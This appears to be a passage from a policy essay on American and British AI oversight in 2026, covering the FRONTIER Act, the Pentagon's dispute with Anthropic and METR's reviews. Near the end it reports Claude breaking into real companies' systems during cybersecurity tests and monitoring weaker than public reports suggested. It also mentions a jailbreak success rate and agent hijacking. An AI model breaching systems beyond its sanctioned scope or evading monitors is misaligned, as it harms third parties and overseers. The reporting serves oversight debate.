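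Republicans welcomed the FTC ruling as a way to make regulators answer to voters, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicise the regulation of nuclear energy and product safety, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Republican argument has some force, because a president can now also dismiss a regulator who is too friendly with industry. Davis-Besse also supports it, because the NRC's commissioners had full protection from dismissal when their staff let the plant keep running. But this protection was most useful when a commissioner opposed something the president wanted, and a president who treats an industry as a security asset usually wants it to grow.

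The ruling also affects the merger cases, because an FTC commissioner who opposes a monopoly that the Defense Department supports now risks being fired as well as losing in court.

It is less clear whether the ruling also applies to scientists and other staff. In *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, Totenberg interviewed Jacob Huebert, a lawyer who had supported Trump's side in the case and thought the president's power extended to staff at every level. If he is right, Congress could not protect the engineers who review a reactor or the researchers who test an AI model. Congress can still require hearings, published evidence and written reasons, and courts can overturn decisions that lack them.

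### The American and British AI institutes

The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

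CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose founding law requires it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. Since October 2025 the department has also run a programme to promote exports of American AI. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but also of resisting foreign regulation that burdens American companies. No statute established CAISI, although a bill drafted in June 2026 would have done so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until Congress acts, a Commerce Secretary can rename CAISI again or close it.

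The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the technology industry. On the day it renamed the institute, the department also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would do more work on crime and national security.

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so both depend on agreements that developers can refuse or abandon. The institutes also have no income of their own, and their heads have no protected term. The agreements still produce useful work. In 2025, CAISI found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. But OpenAI had good reason to want that flaw found, and a developer has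 less reason to invite testers who might delay a profitable release.

CAISI's most prominent public test after the renaming was of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that the model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is important safety information, but Lutnick also used it to promote American AI, arguing that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI would show more independence by publishing an equally blunt comparison of American developers.

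The British institute still works on safety in the wider sense under its new name. In July 2025 it started a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, states that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The report also describes progress. The time an expert needed to get around the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

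In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that moved towards government oversight of the most powerful models, at least where they affect national security, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, which showed that it could restrict a model without any AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented because it covered merely using a model. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. The Secretary can therefore stop a model without having to apply any published safety standard, while the department's testers have no power to stop one.

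### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two proposals would give the Commerce Department a clearer role. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. The bill was one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

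The June version of the congressional plan would have had CAISI license outside evaluators, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act would instead give this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. NRC commissioners need Senate confirmation, so the proposed AI regulator would be less independent than the NRC even after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

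The heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report simultaneously to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could license only evaluators that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost that independence.

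Evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a valuable enough model could justify more danger. Trump ordered the NRC to strike a similar balance. The bill also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an evaluator would not have to count the dangers of lawful military use.

Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Competition would then weaken safety, because the evaluator's customer is the company being evaluated. Licensing evaluators would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since developers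 would still choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act.

The two proposals differ most over how the government could block a model. Both define the harm required for a block as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

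| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk, at a hearing the Secretary runs | A foreseeable and imminent risk, to a judge who owes the department no deference |
| Order of events | The Secretary can block first and hold the hearing afterwards | The department must go to court first |
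| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Later changes to standards | The Under Secretary can write and update rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger were too urgent to give any. The order would last up to 45 days, and during that time a court could hear only constitutional objections. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on new findings. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but could not substitute its own view of the risk for the Secretary's.

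This gives a great deal of power to one politician, because the Secretary would decide to block the model, choose the hearing officer and rule on the developer's objections. The bill does contain one protection against improvised orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

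Anthropic's draft protects developers much better, because federal judges have life tenure and no president can dismiss them. But a judge would have to decide a technical question quickly. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

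### Anthropic's reply to its critics

Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in a longer reply that Anthropic had turned its published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

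Cimino made his largest concession on state law. Anthropic would rewrite the draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also noted that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, because the federal agency that oversees nuclear safety can write detailed rules and refuse a licence, and the draft would give the Commerce Department neither power.

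Cimino defended the requirement to go to court. He wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for dangerous workplaces, but thought the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He also noted that export controls would remain available. He replied that the harm thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

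Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the workplace comparison failed because a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to block a model first and argue about it later. The June order had shown that the government could already do this, though in what he called a "terrible ad hoc fashion". He also believed that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

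Anthropic had good reason for that fear, after an export order and a supply-chain-risk designation in the same year. It also has a commercial interest in the same position, so its motives are hard to separate. A short emergency block that expired unless a judge extended it would address much of Cimino's concern about abuse and Mowshowitz's concern about delay. Terry (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers, and that his proposals had been received coolly outside the company.

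Most of this argument was about a government that blocks too much, but the AEC blocked too little. Neither proposal does much about a Commerce Secretary who would rather not act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could then choose not to act. The evaluator's regular reports would become public within about a month, with sensitive details removed. State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could also sign up to receive the evaluators' reports, but they could not order the developer to stop.

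## How military purchasing changes developers' safety limits

The Defense Department can change what AI developers do through the terms of its contracts, without the new law that the Commerce Department would need to set safety standards for AI models. A customer large enough to set terms for its suppliers is a *dominant buyer*, which economists call a monopsonist. In 2026 the Defense Department demanded that AI suppliers accept any lawful military use of their models, and Anthropic refused.

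### How a large customer loosens limits or tightens them

Suppose three developers share military work that earns each of them $40 million in profit. All three forbid a certain use, and each would give up up to $30 million to keep that limit. If one drops it, the department gives that company all the work, and its profit rises to $120 million. The other two then drop their limits too, because keeping them would mean losing $40 million. Each company ends up with the same profit as before, but without a limit that all three wanted. A developer that valued the limit at $50 million would have kept it and lost the work.

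A dominant buyer can also demand more safety. In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. The US Navy, the only customer for American nuclear submarines, then made shipyards certify the materials and work that keep seawater out of the hull. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century. It has lost one at sea since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not completed the new checks. The Navy had a strong reason to insist on them because its own sailors bore the risk. A large buyer can also add competitors, as government purchasing did when it helped SpaceX enter the launch market.

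The Defense Department dominates the market for AI on classified military networks, but it is a small customer for AI in general. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic feared that the government's bans would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, according to Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Anthropic's estimate is at least twenty times the agreement's maximum yearly value because the bans also covered other federal agencies and the many companies that supply the military.

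### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

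In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the department's staff portal, and the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so the department's purchasing power had loosened the company's limits before the dispute became a crisis.

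Anthropic's chief executive explained the two remaining limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, might one day be critical to national defence. But he thought current models were too unreliable to power them. He had offered to work with the department to improve the models, and it had not accepted.

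Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance was mainly about the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. More capable models would therefore strengthen his case against surveillance, although they would weaken his case against autonomous weapons.

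He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also said Anthropic would help with the handover if the department preferred another supplier.

### The case for "any lawful use"

The government's main argument is that elected officials, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but the public cannot vote out a company's executives. Under a contract for any lawful use, the military must still follow the law and the department's policy that people must exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. If those rules are too weak, Congress can strengthen them for every supplier at once, whereas a company can drop its own limits whenever it wants. If Anthropic may decide which lawful operations its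 product supports, so may a company with worse judgement, which might refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes.

Relying on a supplier's permission during a war was also a practical worry. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander could not have known this in advance.

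The department was also uneasy about how Anthropic trains Claude. The company teaches it a set of moral principles, and nobody can check a finished model by reading its weights. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect the company's views, whatever the contract said.

These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Amodei accepted it was free to do. They are much weaker reasons for restricting Anthropic's business with everyone else. The democratic argument would also be stronger if the "any lawful use" rule had come from Congress rather than from a memorandum by Hegseth.

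### From a contract dispute to a ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

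Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could also do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts. By then the Treasury had begun removing Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prohibited its use. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

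On the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote that they were "very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

### Why two courts disagreed

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

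| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
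| Chance to respond | The government should have heard Anthropic first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The 2018 law's broader wording made it easier to treat an American company as a risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

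The courts also read the facts differently. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin looked at one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. She also found that after delivering a model to the department, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what the military asked it. Only the contract enforced the two limits, and Anthropic might never have known if the department had broken them.

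This answers the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, but only partly answers the fear that it could hide a restriction in the next model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before they use it, and the government never explained to Lin why those tests would miss such a restriction. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If hidden restrictions justify a ban, the same reasoning could apply to every developer.

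The appeals judges had been reluctant to intervene from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably rehear this one. As of late November, the request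 was still pending. The department could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against Hegseth's wider ban remained in force.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms allowed use of OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

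These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, but the term on weapons adds little to existing rules, and the department could loosen it by changing its own policy. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival taking over his company's work.

The other developers had already been moving towards military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records of their dealings that the news site The Intercept sued for. By June 2026 the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements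 for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

These alternatives made it easier for Hegseth to issue an ultimatum, so competition clearly weakened Anthropic's limits. But a monopolist might not have kept its limits either, because Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which a government may be able to do even when it has no other supplier.

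Developers could have resisted by refusing together to sell on these terms, but that might have broken antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Developers acting for safety rather than money would have a better argument, but they might still lose.

Competition also helped people who wanted stricter terms. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban, and OpenAI tightened its terms after the public objected. Competition for consumers therefore worked against competition for military contracts, although consumers' choice of app puts much less pressure on a company than losing access to a government. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, which suggests some of them wanted their own companies to be free to refuse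 as well.

The designation then made it harder for other customers to choose their own models. If the department had only bought a model with looser terms, a contractor that preferred Claude could have kept using it. Under Hegseth's order, the contractor would have had to give up either Claude or its military business. Competition let the department leave Anthropic, but the wider punishment came from the government's power over its other suppliers. Developers watching the dispute learned that refusing a contract term could cost them far more than the contract.

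### Limits on use and tests of safety

Anthropic's limits concerned what the military could do with a model. Safety testing examines the model itself, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or evades its operators' control. A developer's limits on uses such as autonomous weapons do not determine how well it tests its models, and the "any lawful use" rule does not prohibit any safety test.

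The change of suppliers may still have affected how well the military's models are tested. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index gave Anthropic the highest grade and gave an F to xAI, one of the companies whose models the department considered as replacements. The index does not cover models built specially for the military, so it is only weak evidence about them.

A limit on use can also depend on test results. Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons partly because of what it had learned about Claude's errors. A customer that removes such a limit also takes over deciding whether the model is reliable enough. The Defense Department has its own testers and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does, but less about how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. Amodei's offer of joint research would have combined the two kinds of knowledge.

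The department's wish for fewer refusals goes further than its demand for lawful use because it requires developers to train the model differently. Vincent reported in September that the department had begun using frontier models tuned for the military. Separate versions make the department's preferences less likely to spread to the models everyone else uses, but tests of the public model may then reveal little about the military one.

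The department could use its contracts to require better testing, as the navy does with its shipyards. It could ask every supplier for full test results, quick reports of accidents and access for independent evaluators. These requirements wouldn't give a company a say over military operations, so the department could impose them without weakening its argument against Anthropic.

### Excluding foreign suppliers

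Before 2026, supply-chain powers were mainly a concern for foreign companies. Amodei said the government had never before labeled an American company a supply-chain risk. Excluding a foreign supplier can protect a country from espionage or sabotage, but it leaves buyers with fewer suppliers.

The OECD's background paper on security and competition discusses this problem in telecoms, where only a few companies make the main mobile network equipment. In July 2020 Britain told its mobile operators to remove equipment from China's Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which left them relying mainly on Ericsson and Nokia. That dependence has its own dangers. In December 2018 an expired software certificate in Ericsson's equipment cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2 for about a day.

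Britain also lost a supplier that it had examined unusually closely. A centre had inspected Huawei's code since 2010, and in 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects, which officials blamed on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. Britain published no comparable reports on Ericsson or Nokia, so the public could not tell whether their code was better. Excluding Huawei may well have been right, because bad code is dangerous whatever its cause, and a hostile government could exploit it. But new suppliers were slow to appear, even though Britain set aside £250 million to attract them. In the United States, Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to help mostly small carriers replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

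A similar exclusion may be coming in AI. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have adopted these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

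The chairs' concern has some basis, since government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. A customer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to China, but the model could still contain hidden faults. The Defense Department made a similar argument about Claude, but the argument is more convincing for a Chinese developer, because the Chinese government could order the developer to insert such faults.

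The proposed ban would barely affect classified networks, where the military will not run Chinese models anyway. It would affect contractors more, because they would lose a cheap alternative to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some might stop using Chinese models even in their private business to avoid keeping two sets of software, much as some contractors reconsidered Claude. Outside researchers could still download and study the models, but fewer American companies would use them and report their faults.

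American open models could replace some of the lost competition. Customers would have their own copies, so they could keep using a model after a dispute with its developer. But once a developer releases the weights, it can't stop users from removing the safeguards, so its limits on use would be even harder to enforce than Anthropic's were on Claude Gov. If the ban came first, contractors would have fewer suppliers until comparable American models were ready.

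## What secrecy does to safety oversight

Outsiders cannot test the versions of AI models that the Defense Department runs on classified networks. Secrecy would spread much further if the government treated the developers' research as a military secret. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its release could damage national security. Most of what frontier developers hide is therefore a commercial secret, but a government that funded or took over their research could classify it. Even then, the order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal a mistake or to "restrain competition".

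### Who checks a developer now

| Who checks | What they depend on | What classification would change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The developer's invitation, and often its consent to what they publish | They would need security clearances, and officials would decide what they could publish |
| Researchers who use a released model | An ordinary account or downloaded weights | They could test only the public version, which might behave differently |
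| Journalists | Staff who talk, court files and public records | Their sources would risk prison, and agencies could refuse to release the records |
| Courts | Evidence that each side must hand over | The government could withhold evidence, which sometimes ends a case |
| Departing staff | Freedom to describe what they saw | They would have to keep the secrets for life |

Secrecy can weaken oversight by courts too, even though a judge can read secret documents in private. The Supreme Court case that established the government's right to withhold such documents began with an accident in 1948, when an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronics crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. After the Air Force declassified it decades later, the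 families learned that investigators had found an engine fire and missing heat shields. In 2005 an appeals court declined to find that the government had deceived the justices, but secrecy had still kept a maintenance failure hidden from the families for decades.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Keeping the weights secret does little to hinder oversight, because an evaluator can test a model without taking away a copy of its weights.

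It is harder to decide what to do with the results of safety tests, because a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would also instruct attackers. A newer worry is that a future model might learn from published weaknesses how to avoid detection. The online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld information about weaknesses in its monitoring partly for this reason, to keep it out of search indexes and training data. This is a good reason to delay publishing a weakness until the company has fixed it, but a much poorer reason to withhold how many weaknesses there were or how long they lasted.

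Developers also keep secrets from each other. A company without domestic rivals would have less need for secrecy, so consolidation could in principle make it more open. But the company would still have Chinese competitors, and a government that considered it a national asset would probably want more secrecy.

### What METR saw

METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) and gave METR a fuller one. The report covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

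Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

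Anyone relying on the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The public now knows the monitoring was weaker than it looked, but still cannot see the examples or judge whether METR read them correctly. METR was also limited, since it based its review only on the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR did not change its conclusions.

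Outside reviewers can also help just by asking for files. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, found a set that their first search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

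### A verdict without the evidence

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. It also gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had kept the right to remove confidential facts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to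 disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR that month. The public version of its risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. It also thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

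In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Readers could judge for themselves how serious that was, but they cannot judge most of the evidence behind the November assessment because they cannot see it.

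Even Parliament cannot see METR's unredacted assessment of AI research and development at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for it. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. State secrets can be easier for legislators to see than commercial ones. American intelligence agencies, for example, have a legal duty to keep two congressional committees informed of their classified work.

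Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, the public therefore has to trust their judgement on an open scientific question. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work and let scientists who gain nothing from faster development challenge the conclusions.

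Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. These are real weaknesses, but METR has published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring and evidence, which suggests that it provides some check. Requiring security clearances would create a similar problem, because the government could end an evaluator's access by revoking their clearance.

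### Staff who speak out

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, then publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Digital Market Reports reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

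Classification would have limited these warnings, though not prevented them. Someone with a clearance can still resign and say that a project frightens them, but they cannot describe the test result that frightened them, and they may have to submit what they write to government censors first. If officials then said the project was safe, the public would have no evidence to judge who was right.

Companies can also silence people. Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff could lose valuable shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists published them. If the agreements had been classified, an employee who leaked them would have risked prosecution.

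### Whistleblowing about classified work

Since January 2026, California law has protected some safety staff at frontier developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, but not if they go to a newspaper. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally.

Many staff on a government project would probably be contractors. A 2013 defence law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the law would work well for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks that a danger may be hard to prove in advance. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

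The 2013 law gives nobody a right to reveal classified information and does not cover work for the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules. Their staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general decided that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back. Congress got it only after the inspector general told its intelligence committees that it existed.

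These channels can bring a warning to people with the power to act on it. If those people do nothing, an employee who goes to the press can face up to ten years in prison per count under the Espionage Act of 1917, and courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, is the strongest evidence that a secret organisation can be safe. Its designs are classified, only a few companies supply it, and it has one customer. By its own count, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. The submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank, but surveys of the wrecks found no significant leak from either reactor. Naval Reactors does not count the loss of the *Thresher* as a reactor accident, even though the submarine's reactor probably shut down automatically, which protected the reactor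 but left the crew without the power to surface.

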